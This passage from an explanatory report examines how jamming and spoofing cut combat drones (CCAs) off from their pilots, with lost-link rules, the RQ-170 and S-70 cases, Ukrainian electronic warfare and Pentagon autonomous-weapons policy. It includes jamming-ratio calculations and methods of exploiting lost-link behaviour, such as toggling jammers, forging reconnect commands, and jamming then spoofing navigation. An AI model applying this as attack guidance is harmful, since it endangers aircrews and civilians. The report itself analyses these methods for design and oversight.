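Both distances are measured to the receiving aircraft. Suppose a jammer 100 kilometres from a CCA transmits with 100 times the controller's power. If the controller is 10 kilometres away, the ratio is 100 × (10 ÷ 100)², or 1, so the two signals arrive equally strong. If the controller is 20 kilometres away, the jamming is four times as strong as the controller's signal.

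JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022) gives the general rule that jamming becomes more effective as the link gets longer. Sending a wingman ahead lengthens its link and brings it closer to the jammer. In the table, the pilot stays 120 kilometres from the jammer while the CCA flies straight towards it. The jammer is 100 times as powerful as either aircraft's radio.

| CCA's distance ahead of the pilot | CCA's distance from the jammer | Ratio for orders to the CCA | Ratio for reports to the pilot |
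|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 110 km | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 20 km | 100 km | 4 | 2.8 |
| 30 km | 90 km | 11 | 6.3 |
| 60 km | 60 km | 100 | 25 |

Moving the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) from 20 to 60 kilometres ahead of the pilot makes jamming 25 times worse for the pilot's orders. The CCA's reports are affected less because jamming acts on the receiver, and the pilot's receiver is further from the jammer than the CCA's. The link can therefore fail in one direction only, so that the pilot can still monitor the aircraft but can't command it.

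Radio designers can change these numbers substantially. A spread-spectrum radio spreads each message over a much wider band of frequencies than it needs, in a pattern that the intended receiver knows. The receiver uses the pattern to recombine the message, while the interference stays spread out. According to the textbook *EW 102*, this advantage, called the processing gain, generally equals the transmission bandwidth divided by the information bandwidth. A message that needs 10 kilohertz but occupies 1 megahertz has a gain of 100, or 20 decibels.

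Some of that gain goes on losses in the equipment, and some on lifting the signal far enough above the noise to be readable. The rest is the jamming margin:

jamming margin = processing gain − system losses − required signal-to-noise ratio (all in decibels)

With losses of 2 decibels and a required ratio of 8 decibels, the margin is 10 decibels, so the radio can tolerate jamming ten times stronger than the signal. With that margin, the table shows that the link works in both directions at 20 kilometres and fails in both at 60. At 30 kilometres, the reports get through but the orders don't.

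Spreading each message across more of a band leaves room for fewer messages. An order to patrol an area is short enough to spread widely, but live video isn't. Intent-based command therefore makes the link harder to jam, as well as reducing the pilot's workload.

A directional antenna also helps, because it receives well from one direction and poorly from others. A CCA flying towards the enemy is ideally placed to use one, with the pilot behind it and the jammer in front. If its antenna collected 20 times less power from the front than from the rear, the ratio of 100 at 60 kilometres would fall to 5, within the margin. The benefit shrinks if a second jammer gets behind the CCA, or if the CCA turns faster than the antenna can follow. Some antennas can instead steer a null, a direction of deliberately poor reception, towards the jammer. But a fighter formation is an extremely mobile network,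 and according to a textbook chapter from Argos Press, null-steering has limited practical use in highly mobile networks, where friendly units change position rapidly.

### What the supervisor can see

When an enemy jams the datalink, the pilot usually notices that reports from the CCA have stopped but can't tell why, because a broken radio, a mountain in the way or the loss of the aircraft would also stop them. The symbol on the screen stays at the CCA's last reported position, and the pilot can only estimate where it has gone since.

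An enemy can also jam satellite navigation, which is separate from the datalink. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, reports that Ukraine has to jam the navigation signals of some Russian drones, because jamming an operator's link has no effect on a drone that navigates by itself. A CCA that loses satellite navigation may still have a working datalink, so the pilot can send it orders. But it has to navigate by other methods, such as inertial navigation, which adds up measured accelerations and becomes less accurate over time. The aircraft then follows an order such as "stay south of this line" less exactly. If it reports that its position could be wrong by two kilometres, the pilot can move the line two kilometres south.

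Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. If an enemy spoofs the satellite signals, the CCA can report a false position over a working link, and the cockpit display will show the aircraft following its instructions. The fighter's radar might reveal the difference if the CCA is close enough and the pilot thinks to compare. The CCA's inertial system can provide another check, since a sudden jump in satellite position without matching acceleration is suspicious, but a slow drift is harder to catch.

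An enemy can also forge orders. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) interviewed a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret", whose unit sends Russian drones commands while posing as their operators. For a time, the unit exploited an instruction to reconnect, which made a drone drop its real controller, fail to find it again and fall to the ground. Military links normally guard against forgery by attaching a code to each message that only a holder of the secret key can produce, but the code does not help a real order get through.

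### What the aircraft does next

Someone has to choose the aircraft's response to a lost link in advance. Returning to base is the obvious choice for a $30 million aircraft, but it lets an enemy remove CCAs from a battle without shooting at them. The officer called Secret described exploiting a similar response in some Russian drones, which turned back towards the last place where they had a stable signal, then resumed their attack when the jamming stopped. By switching the jammer on and off, the unit kept a drone going back and forth until it ran out of fuel. A CCA could avoid this by continuing to base even if the link came back, but the enemy would still have removed it from the battle. An enemy could also ambush aircraft along a predictable route back to base.

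If the interruption is likely to be short, the CCA can hold at an agreed point. Holding uses fuel, and an aircraft circling within range of enemy missiles is easy to hit. Holding further back is safer and makes the link more likely to return, but the CCA contributes little to the fight from there.

Continuing the task makes sense if the jammed area is small. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 and based on dozens of interviews, describes a kit called VGI-9. Its "cruise control" locks the drone's height, speed and direction so that it flies out the other side of the jamming. The drone soon emerges because portable Russian jammers protect a radius of only 200 to 300 metres. A jet facing a powerful jammer, however, might stay out of contact for the rest of its mission and could carry out a task that the pilot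 had been trying to cancel.

Rejoining the fighter makes the link harder to jam. In the table, closing from 60 kilometres to 20 cuts the jamming ratio for orders from 100 to 4. But the fighter is hard to find, because it has moved since the last message and may be avoiding transmissions to stay hidden. A meeting point can be set in advance, but an aircraft that approaches friendly jets without answering the radio risks a collision or a missile from its own side. It may also lead the enemy to the pilot.

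Another aircraft can relay the messages. A relay with the same radio, halfway between the pilot and a CCA 60 kilometres ahead, would cut the ratio at the CCA from 100 to 25, which is still above the margin of 10 in the example. The relay can also fail without being jammed. In December 2020 the US Air Force used an XQ-58A drone to carry equipment connecting an F-22 and an F-35, whose datalinks don't match. Shephard Media's *USAF makes strides in stealthy connectivity, hypersonics and use of AI* reports that the connection failed after take-off. The drone still flew semi-autonomously with the fighters.

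A satellite link can also be lost because the satellite's owner cuts off service. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite internet service on 1 February 2026. This reduced Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges, according to ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Russian forces had already begun to use mesh networks, in which radios pass on one another's messages, and they looked for other substitutes. An air force that depends on a commercial network should plan for losing access even when nobody is jamming it.

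A CCA could combine several of these responses, for instance by continuing for two minutes, rejoining if the link is still down, and returning to base when fuel runs low. The pilot has to remember the sequence, because it is the only basis for guessing where the aircraft is after contact is lost. A simple, consistent rule helps the pilot predict the aircraft's movements, but an enemy who has watched it a few times can predict them just as well. More elaborate rules are harder to exploit but also make the aircraft more difficult to supervise, particularly when three of them lose contact at different moments.

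### Permission given in advance

All of these responses leave open whether the CCA may use its weapons. With pre-authorisation, the pilot or a commander permits specified actions in advance, within stated limits. For example, a pilot could allow a CCA to attack one type of air-defence radar, inside a square 20 kilometres across, within the next 15 minutes, with no more than two missiles. The CCA could then complete the attack without further communication.

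Each limit does part of a live supervisor's job. The target description stands in for looking at the contact to confirm what it is. The area stands in for checking who else is nearby, since a commander can keep friendly forces out of it. The time limit stands in for calling off the attack, because the permission ends even if a cancellation never arrives. The cap on missiles limits how much damage one wrong identification can do.

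These substitutes work only if the facts behind them stay true. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second crosses the square in 80 seconds, so checking the radar picture before sending the CCA reveals little about who will be there ten minutes later. Pre-authorised attacks on aircraft therefore need either very short time limits or airspace from which everyone else has been excluded. Attacks on a ground radar are easier to pre-authorise, because the radar moves slowly and its transmissions help identify it. But the CCA may be unable to tell that the radar is now next to a shelter full of civilians.

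The enemy can also attack the limits themselves. The CCA depends on its navigation to know where the square is, so a spoofed position five kilometres to the west moves the real attack area five kilometres to the east. A pilot who could see the CCA's camera picture might notice, but the permission is meant for when nobody can see it. The CCA should therefore treat the permission as void if its navigation sources disagree by more than a set amount, although this lets an enemy who can disturb the navigation stop the attack.

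The event that triggers permission to fire also matters. An air force could order a CCA to request approval before firing while the link works, and to decide on its own whether to fire once the link fails. The enemy could then widen the aircraft's authority by switching on a jammer, perhaps while the CCA was over a town. A safer rule is that losing the link never adds a permission. The pilot would have to approve the attack explicitly and set its limits while the link still worked, and the approval would expire like any other. Under this rule, fewer CCAs would enter jamming with permission to shoot, and some would return with their missiles unused.

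Simple systems that can attack without a link already exist. CSIS describes ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on for strike drones. Its makers can upload a mission to find and destroy targets within a specified zone without further communication. A soldier setting up such a mission makes all the decisions about the place and type of target before take-off. The next section discusses whether the law and Pentagon policy permit such attacks.

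### CODE, and the tests since

DARPA, the US military's research agency, worked on this problem for years before the CCA programme. Its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) project developed software for existing drones. *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) Phase 2 Flight Tests* (Hoffman, 2018) describes a concept in which several aircraft find, track, identify and engage targets "under established rules of engagement", with a single human mission commander. The commander would supply the intent and the rules, and the aircraft would divide the work among themselves.

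DARPA (2018) reported three weeks of ground and flight tests with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. The mission commander gave the aircraft objectives, and they cooperated to navigate and search. When testers cut off communications and satellite navigation "for extended periods", the aircraft kept to the mission's intent without live direction. DARPA (2019) described a February 2019 demonstration at Yuma, Arizona, in which six RQ-23 Tigersharks flew with up to 14 simulated aircraft. The team ran it four times, activating virtual targets and threats, and the aircraft completed their objectives without communications or GPS. At the time, DARPA was transferring the software to the Navy.

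CODE is good evidence that a group of drones can carry on a shared task without a supervisor, but much weaker evidence about supervision, because the targets and threats were virtual and the testers decided when the link went down. A real jammer might let one message in five through, which could leave some aircraft with a new order and others with the old one. DARPA's summaries also don't report how often the aircraft chose something the commander would have vetoed. Anyone assessing CCAs would want that number before agreeing with the agency's verdict, which C4ISRNET reported in *DARPA claims drone autonomy program an undeniable success* (2019).

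Published tests since then have mostly focused on making the connection work. Neither The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) nor the accounts of the F-35's test with the same type of drone describe anyone cutting the connection to see what the aircraft and pilot do. The Air Force may well have done so in private, and would have good reasons not to publish its lost-link rules. The 2018 and 2019 flights remain the best public demonstration of American combat drones working together through a long break in communications, but they used aircraft much slower than a CCA.

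### The RQ-170 in Iran

At the end of November 2011, US operators lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth drone made by Lockheed Martin. Officials told ABC News that it was on a mission for the CIA (Martinez, 2011, *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*). Days later, Iran displayed the aircraft largely intact. Both governments accept these basic facts.

Accounts differ on how the captured U.S. drone came down, and Iran's account changed within a day. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011) notes that some initial reports from Iran suggested a shootdown, before a military official told the Fars news agency that an electronic warfare unit had taken control of the drone. An unnamed Iranian engineer gave a fuller version in Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer,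 whom Schneier (2011) quotes at length in *More on the Captured U.S. Drone*, said that jamming the communications would "force the bird into autopilot", and that false satellite signals then made the drone land where the Iranians wanted, without anyone having to break into the control link.

American officials blamed a malfunction. One called the hijacking claim "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack*. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reported that a navigation failure was the probable cause and that officials had no evidence of hacking, but added that it wasn't clear how they would know. Anyone who accepts the malfunction theory also has to explain why the aircraft was in such good condition.

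The spoofing story also has a technical problem. The Aviationist argued in *Infographic* (2011) that the RQ-170's lost-link procedure did not include landing by itself at its home base. If a local crew normally handled the landing, a false position alone would not have made the aircraft attempt one. GPS specialists cited in Owano's *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (2011) thought the technique was possible but were not confident about it. That caution still seems right, because nobody has publicly proved that Iran spoofed the drone. People who cite the case as a known hijacking are overstating the evidence.

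The claimed method is worth taking seriously when designing a CCA, whether or not Iran used it. The enemy first jams the link to cut off the supervisor and put the aircraft into a predictable state, then spoofs the navigation on which that state depends. If an aircraft needs satellite signals to find its way home after losing the link, its safeguard against jamming depends on signals that the enemy can attack at the same time.

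### The S-70 over Ukraine

The second case involves the S-70 Okhotnik, an aircraft much more like a CCA. It is Russia's companion drone for the Su-57 and weighs more than 20 tonnes. On 5 October 2024, videos from around Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine showed two aircraft flying one behind the other. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) describes a streak of smoke leaving the rear aircraft and hitting the one ahead. The wreckage fell in Ukrainian-controlled territory.

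Early reports wrongly credited Ukraine with shooting down a Russian fighter. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* repeated that claim from Ukrainian forces, but the debris and footage pointed to a Russian drone shot down by a Russian aircraft. Most accounts identify that aircraft as an Su-57, although Janes noted that the video alone couldn't confirm this.

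The cause is even less certain. According to Janes, unnamed Russian defence officials told Russian news channels that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and its escort destroyed it for safety. Janes concluded from the imagery that Russia appeared to be flying the S-70 on real missions over Ukraine, so "test flight" may be an incomplete description. BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that neither government commented officially. Analysts thought the Russians had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. The fighter's pilot may have been trying to restore contact before somebody decided to destroy the S-70 to keep it out of Ukrainian hands.

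If that interpretation is right, the Russians' last means of supervising the drone was to shoot it down. That required a crewed fighter to fly close to the drone and head into Ukrainian air defences, which defeats much of the purpose of sending a drone. The Ukrainians still got the wreckage. A pilot supervising three CCAs could hardly chase down all of them.

A self-destruct system could destroy the aircraft without a fighter. Government Executive reported that American officials had hoped the RQ-170 would destroy itself, but it didn't. A system that blows up the aircraft whenever contact is lost would let an enemy destroy CCAs by jamming them, and one that waits for a command needs the link that has failed. A plausible compromise is to end the flight only if several conditions are met together, such as a long silence, a failed attempt to return and a position deep in enemy territory. Engineers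 would then have to make sure that the CCA could judge its position correctly while being spoofed.

### Jamming and onboard guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides far more evidence than two aircraft can. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reports, using Institute for the Study of War figures, that the share of Russian attack and decoy drones sent astray by electronic warfare rose to 45% in late 2024. A "lost" drone didn't reach its intended target, but it may have landed in a field or hit something else. Because of this, and because the total includes decoys, 45% isn't the share of attacks prevented.

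Jamming also disrupts small Ukrainian drones. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with cheap drones flown by live video succeed only about 10–15% of the time, or 30–50% with highly skilled operators. Missions fail because of jamming, hills that block the signal, moving targets and mistakes. With onboard guidance, the operator finds the target and locks on to it, and the drone then steers itself through the final approach even if the link fails. CSIS estimates that this raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

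Those numbers deserve some caution because CSIS relied partly on interviews with manufacturers. It also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, the low end of what its own percentages imply. Some improvement is believable, since the link tends to fail near the target, where the jammers are. In 2024, however, Ukraine began buying only 10,000 such drones, out of nearly 2 million built that year. A person still chose the target in these systems, so onboard guidance mostly replaced manual steering.

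By 2026, engineers on both sides had found several ways around jamming:

- The share of fibre-optic drones in the Ukrainian National Guard's drone use rose from about a fifth to 70%, as Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports. They trail a cable, so they have no radio link to jam.
- Russia's Geran attack drones were due to get antennas with 20 elements, according to Mukhina. Such an array can reject interference from several directions.
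- Some Gerans compare the ground below with stored map images, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, so they rely less on satellites.
- Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) credit better satellite navigation equipment.

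The electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary." A lost-link rule that works in a CCA's first month of combat may therefore need replacing in the second month.

A drone can keep attacking after it has been jammed, as Russia's attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 showed. Russia sent 29 jet-powered drones at the city and its suburbs. Nine people died, and the drones damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that one Ukrainian system was blocking GPS guidance over the capital and another was blocking radio control, so the drones were using their own guidance and attacking essentially "anywhere". UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare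 Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* gives the same explanation.

The deaths and damage are well documented, but the account of how the drones chose their targets comes from one side. The broader claim has some support. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, states that Russia uses weapons that navigate without satellites and keep guiding themselves after losing contact with their operator, but it cites Ukrainian intelligence for weapons that search for and select their own targets. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that analysts see the recent daytime attacks as a way to train and calibrate autonomous systems.

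If Beskrestnov is right, the jamming removed whatever human control remained and left the explosives in the air. A careful air force would instead want a CCA to become less likely to attack as its information got worse. This depends on the lost-link rules, and a country that wants to terrorise a city can set different ones with much the same technology.

### Small drones and combat jets

Most Ukrainian drones are poor models for a CCA. They fly low, where hills and buildings block the signal, and their operators steer by live video, which needs an almost continuous link. A jet at 10,000 metres has a line of sight of roughly 400 kilometres over flat ground, has room for better antennas and navigation equipment, and needs only short orders. But a jammer 300 kilometres away also has a line of sight to the jet. The jet can't trail a cable, and comparing the ground with stored images won't help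 much over the Pacific.

The consequences of failure differ even more. A soldier who loses a cheap drone to jamming can launch another, and needing eight or nine to hit a target may be acceptable. An air force with 150 CCAs can't accept losses at that rate. It also needs its aircraft to return and land under jamming. One-way attack drones, even the jet-powered Gerans that are closer to a CCA in speed, only have to reach their targets.

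RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* adds a strategic reason for caution. Ukraine is a world leader in military drones, but in August 2025 it was still taking heavy casualties and slowly losing ground. Russian forces have also concentrated on countering drones, so a NATO air force that copied Ukraine would be using the methods Russia has practised most against. This is an argument against relying on masses of small drones, and CCAs are arguably a different approach. Still, it suggests that success rates from the Ukrainian front shouldn't be used directly to forecast air combat.

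The American company Skydio told CSIS that it had designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the likely opponents in Iraq and Afghanistan did little jamming. The drone used fixed frequencies and struggled badly in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years while developing a replacement. A CCA designed around outdated assumptions about enemy jamming could fail in the same way, and its makers may have less than two years to fix it.

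Friendly jamming can also disrupt the link. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones in shared airspace. The US Marine Corps wants its first MQ-58s mainly for electronic warfare, which will put powerful transmitters close to other aircraft that need to receive weak command signals. By the jamming formula, a friendly jammer 10 kilometres from a CCA has the same effect as an enemy jammer with 100 times its power at 100 kilometres.

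## What human judgment do the rules require?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so an attack by a CCA that has lost its link comes under the general law of war. Whoever orders the attack must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. American forces must also follow the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which covers armed systems that select targets or help a person engage them. The directive permits attacks without a working link, including some in which the machine picks the target, but senior officials must first approve most weapons designed to pick their own targets.

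### Judgment without manual control

The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), judgment here means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require anyone to control the weapon manually. For example, a commander exercises judgment by studying an area, finding no civilians there, and sending in a CCA with two missiles and a 15-minute limit, even if nobody approves either shot.

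In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no such rule. Test teams go further than the directive by requiring CCA software to get human permission before every shot. Commanders could relax that practice without breaking the directive, provided they got any approvals it requires.

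The U.S. Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

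These correspond roughly to a human in, out of and on the loop. The classification doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. A CCA with advanced software is still semi-autonomous if the pilot always chooses which aircraft it attacks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that Israel's Harpy drone, which has searched for radar transmissions and attacked their source since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous.

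### Three attacks after the link fails

If a pilot orders a CCA to attack, an enemy then jams the link, and the CCA carries out the order alone, the category depends on what the pilot selected beforehand.

| What the pilot selected | What the CCA decides alone | Category |
|---|---|---|
| One enemy aircraft | How and when to attack it | Semi-autonomous |
| A particular flight of four enemy aircraft | Also which of the four to attack first | Semi-autonomous |
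| Any aircraft of a given type | Which aircraft to attack, if it finds any | Autonomous |

The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon track a target, choose when to fire and guide itself to impact, as long as an operator selected the target. Many homing missiles already work this way. In principle, then, a CCA that loses its link can still attack the one aircraft its operator selected. The rule is harder to apply if the CCA also loses sight of that aircraft, because a fast fighter could be 18 kilometres away after a minute. If the CCA then finds two similar aircraft and picks one, it has arguably selected a target itself.

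The directive allows some uncertainty of this kind. Under it, a missile that finds its target only after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximise the chance that nothing else will be in the seeker's view. An air force could hold a CCA to a similar standard by making it abandon the attack once the target could have moved too far, or once a second aircraft appeared nearby. But the directive does not give a figure for how sure the CCA has to be.

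The directive lists "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a specific target group, so a pilot can select all four aircraft in a flight at once and leave the order of attack to the CCA. The difficulty is deciding how long the aircraft still count as that group. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it isn't clear whether the drones may search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Fighters scatter much faster than tanks, and others may join them. A CCA that has tracked all four continuously can still distinguish the ones the pilot chose, but one that has lost track of them can only search for similar aircraft.

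A pilot who authorizes a CCA to attack any aircraft of a given type has approved a description and may not know whether anything matching it is nearby. By contrast, a pilot who selects a particular flight has considered those aircraft, in that place, and decided that they should be attacked. The directive excludes "a particular model of tank or aircraft" from its definition of a specific target group. When the CCA identifies a real object that fits the description, that identification is the selection of a target under the directive. Since no operator intervenes afterwards, the CCA is an autonomous weapon.

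Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27, so a CCA with permission to attack any Su-27 over Ukraine might shoot down an aircraft from the side it was supporting. Limits on area, time and number of missiles would reduce that danger, but the permission would still cover a type of target rather than a specific group. A CCA pre-authorised to attack any radar of one type is therefore also an autonomous weapon, however tight its limits are.

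Software that could select its own targets doesn't automatically make an aircraft autonomous under the directive. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly run a whole mission alone, although their operators make the final decision to attack. An air force can field a similar CCA as semi-autonomous if the aircraft has no mode meant for choosing its own targets. The difference may then be a software setting, and the directive makes commanders responsible for not changing it without approval.

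### Review, exceptions and waiver

An autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. These officials check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the intended time and area, that its design accounts for the risk to anyone who isn't a target, and that testers have tried it against an enemy who interferes with it. Lawyers also review the weapon at both stages.

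The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review, though not from ordinary testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks, by engaging equipment rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, also by engaging equipment
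- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

These exceptions could cover much of what a CCA does. Under a pilot's supervision, it could automatically shoot down a missile heading for the pilot's F-22 or for the CCA itself. A Marine Corps MQ-58 could probably choose which radars to jam, since jamming doesn't destroy anything. None of the exceptions covers hunting enemy fighters by type.

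The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The general requirement to design for human judgment still applies after a waiver, but senior officials don't have to check that the designers have met it. Wars produce urgent needs, so the waiver is most likely to matter when CCAs are fighting.

An approved weapon needs a new review if there is a substantial change in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. This could be inconvenient for the CCA programme, because the Air Force wants to swap mission autonomy software between aircraft and update it often. Approval of an autonomous mode with one company's software might not cover the same aircraft running another company's. If electronic warfare changes as fast as it does in Ukraine, reviewers would have to decide repeatedly whether a new enemy jammer counts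 as a substantial change.

### Supervising an aircraft that nobody can reach

Two of the four exceptions apply only to operator-supervised weapons. When the link fails, the operator of a CCA can no longer intervene, and the directive doesn't state directly whether the weapon still counts as operator-supervised.

A CCA whose operator loses the veto as soon as an enemy switches on a jammer doesn't seem to meet the definition, which requires that operators be able to intervene "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The glossary's causes of failure include communications degradation, jamming and spoofing. One could argue that the CCA still qualifies because the definition concerns the weapon's design, and a CCA with a working veto button has the right design even while somebody is jamming it. The stricter reading seems better, especially since CCAs are expected to face jamming.

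A designer could solve the problem by making the CCA stop selecting targets when it loses contact, so that any engagement the operator can't interrupt would end by itself. But a CCA defending an F-22 would then stop shooting down missiles when the enemy jammed it, possibly in the middle of the attack. An air force that wants the CCA to keep selecting targets after losing contact could put it through the senior review as an autonomous weapon. It shouldn't use the exception for supervised weapons and then rely on what the aircraft does unsupervised.

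Another requirement in the directive helps only partly. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A CCA with no link can't get that input, so it must end the engagement. But the requirement applies only when the CCA is about to exceed its limits. A CCA that is still inside the square with five minutes left may continue, even if nobody can reach it.

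### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The first version of the directive, dated 21 November 2012, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons carried by uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and engage any target that an authorised human operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence.

Several provisions now partly replace it. A semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, whether or not it has a communications link. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the senior review, so an air force can't add a mode that selects and attacks targets by itself under jamming and still call the aircraft semi-autonomous. Designers must also reduce the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming.

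Little has changed for a CCA that is meant to choose its own targets when jammed, because the 2012 version also sent most autonomous weapons to senior officials for review. Losing the 2012 sentence matters more for unintended behaviour. The current definition depends on what a weapon "is intended to" do, so a CCA that attacked the wrong aircraft because of a software fault under jamming would still be classed as a semi-autonomous weapon, though a defective one. The 2012 sentence gave engineers a specific way to test for that fault, which was to cut the link and see whether the aircraft attacked anything new. Testers can still do this, and the general testing rules arguably oblige them to, but no rule now explicitly requires it.

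The 2023 version also added the defence of uncrewed vehicles to the exceptions, which in 2012 covered the defence of crewed platforms and installations. Other changes were cosmetic. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the original definition of an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention "by a human operator". The 2023 version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person.

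Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the update, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the revision seemed designed to make it easier to bring autonomous weapons into service. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the main test stayed the same while the new text clarified the approval process and exempted a few more weapons from it.

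### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but that notice need not be public.

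The government justifies faster deployment by arguing that earlier administrations slowed the military's adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", while rivals built autonomous weapons "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum orders officials to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A CCA whose link is jammed does not meet that definition until the link returns, unless instructions loaded before take-off count as corrective action. If the rewritten directive does not settle whether they count, commanders will have to guess.

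CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues more fully for moving quickly. Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine, it argues, and the United States can't match that by deliberating, so American forces should experiment with autonomy in their own exercises now. The recommendation is sensible, since testers can find faults in exercises without killing anyone. The evidence about Russia is less consistent, because the paper reports that nobody has fielded true autonomy from search to strike aboard a drone, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

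CSIS also wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that commands other weapons. For a pilot with four CCAs, this could cover the planning program that assigns each aircraft a contact to attack, even if that program runs in the fighter's cockpit. If the definition covered only the individual CCAs, every aircraft could appear to be following an order even though no person had chosen any of the targets.

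The 2023 text does not require a human in the loop for lethal systems, though other commentary has assumed that it does. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) speculated that the update might relax the rules for lower-risk systems while keeping "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems".

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, a Marine Corps veteran, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He added that allies might then restrict American bases or flights over their territory, and that an enemy who understood this could deliberately cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. He asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him the week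 after the letter.

Gallego's point about manipulation applies well to CCAs. An enemy who spoofed a CCA's navigation near an allied city might gain more from the political damage than from the loss of the aircraft. But the letter doesn't show that 90 days is too short, nor does the memorandum show that the present review is too slow. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process. Outsiders can't judge either claim without knowing how many reviews took place and how long they took.

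Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was fairly relaxed about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. That is true, but the people who want reliable weapons aren't always the people with a deadline to field them. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission statement, as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is about building uncrewed weapons rapidly and cheaply, and doesn't mention human judgment.

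### What Congress has done

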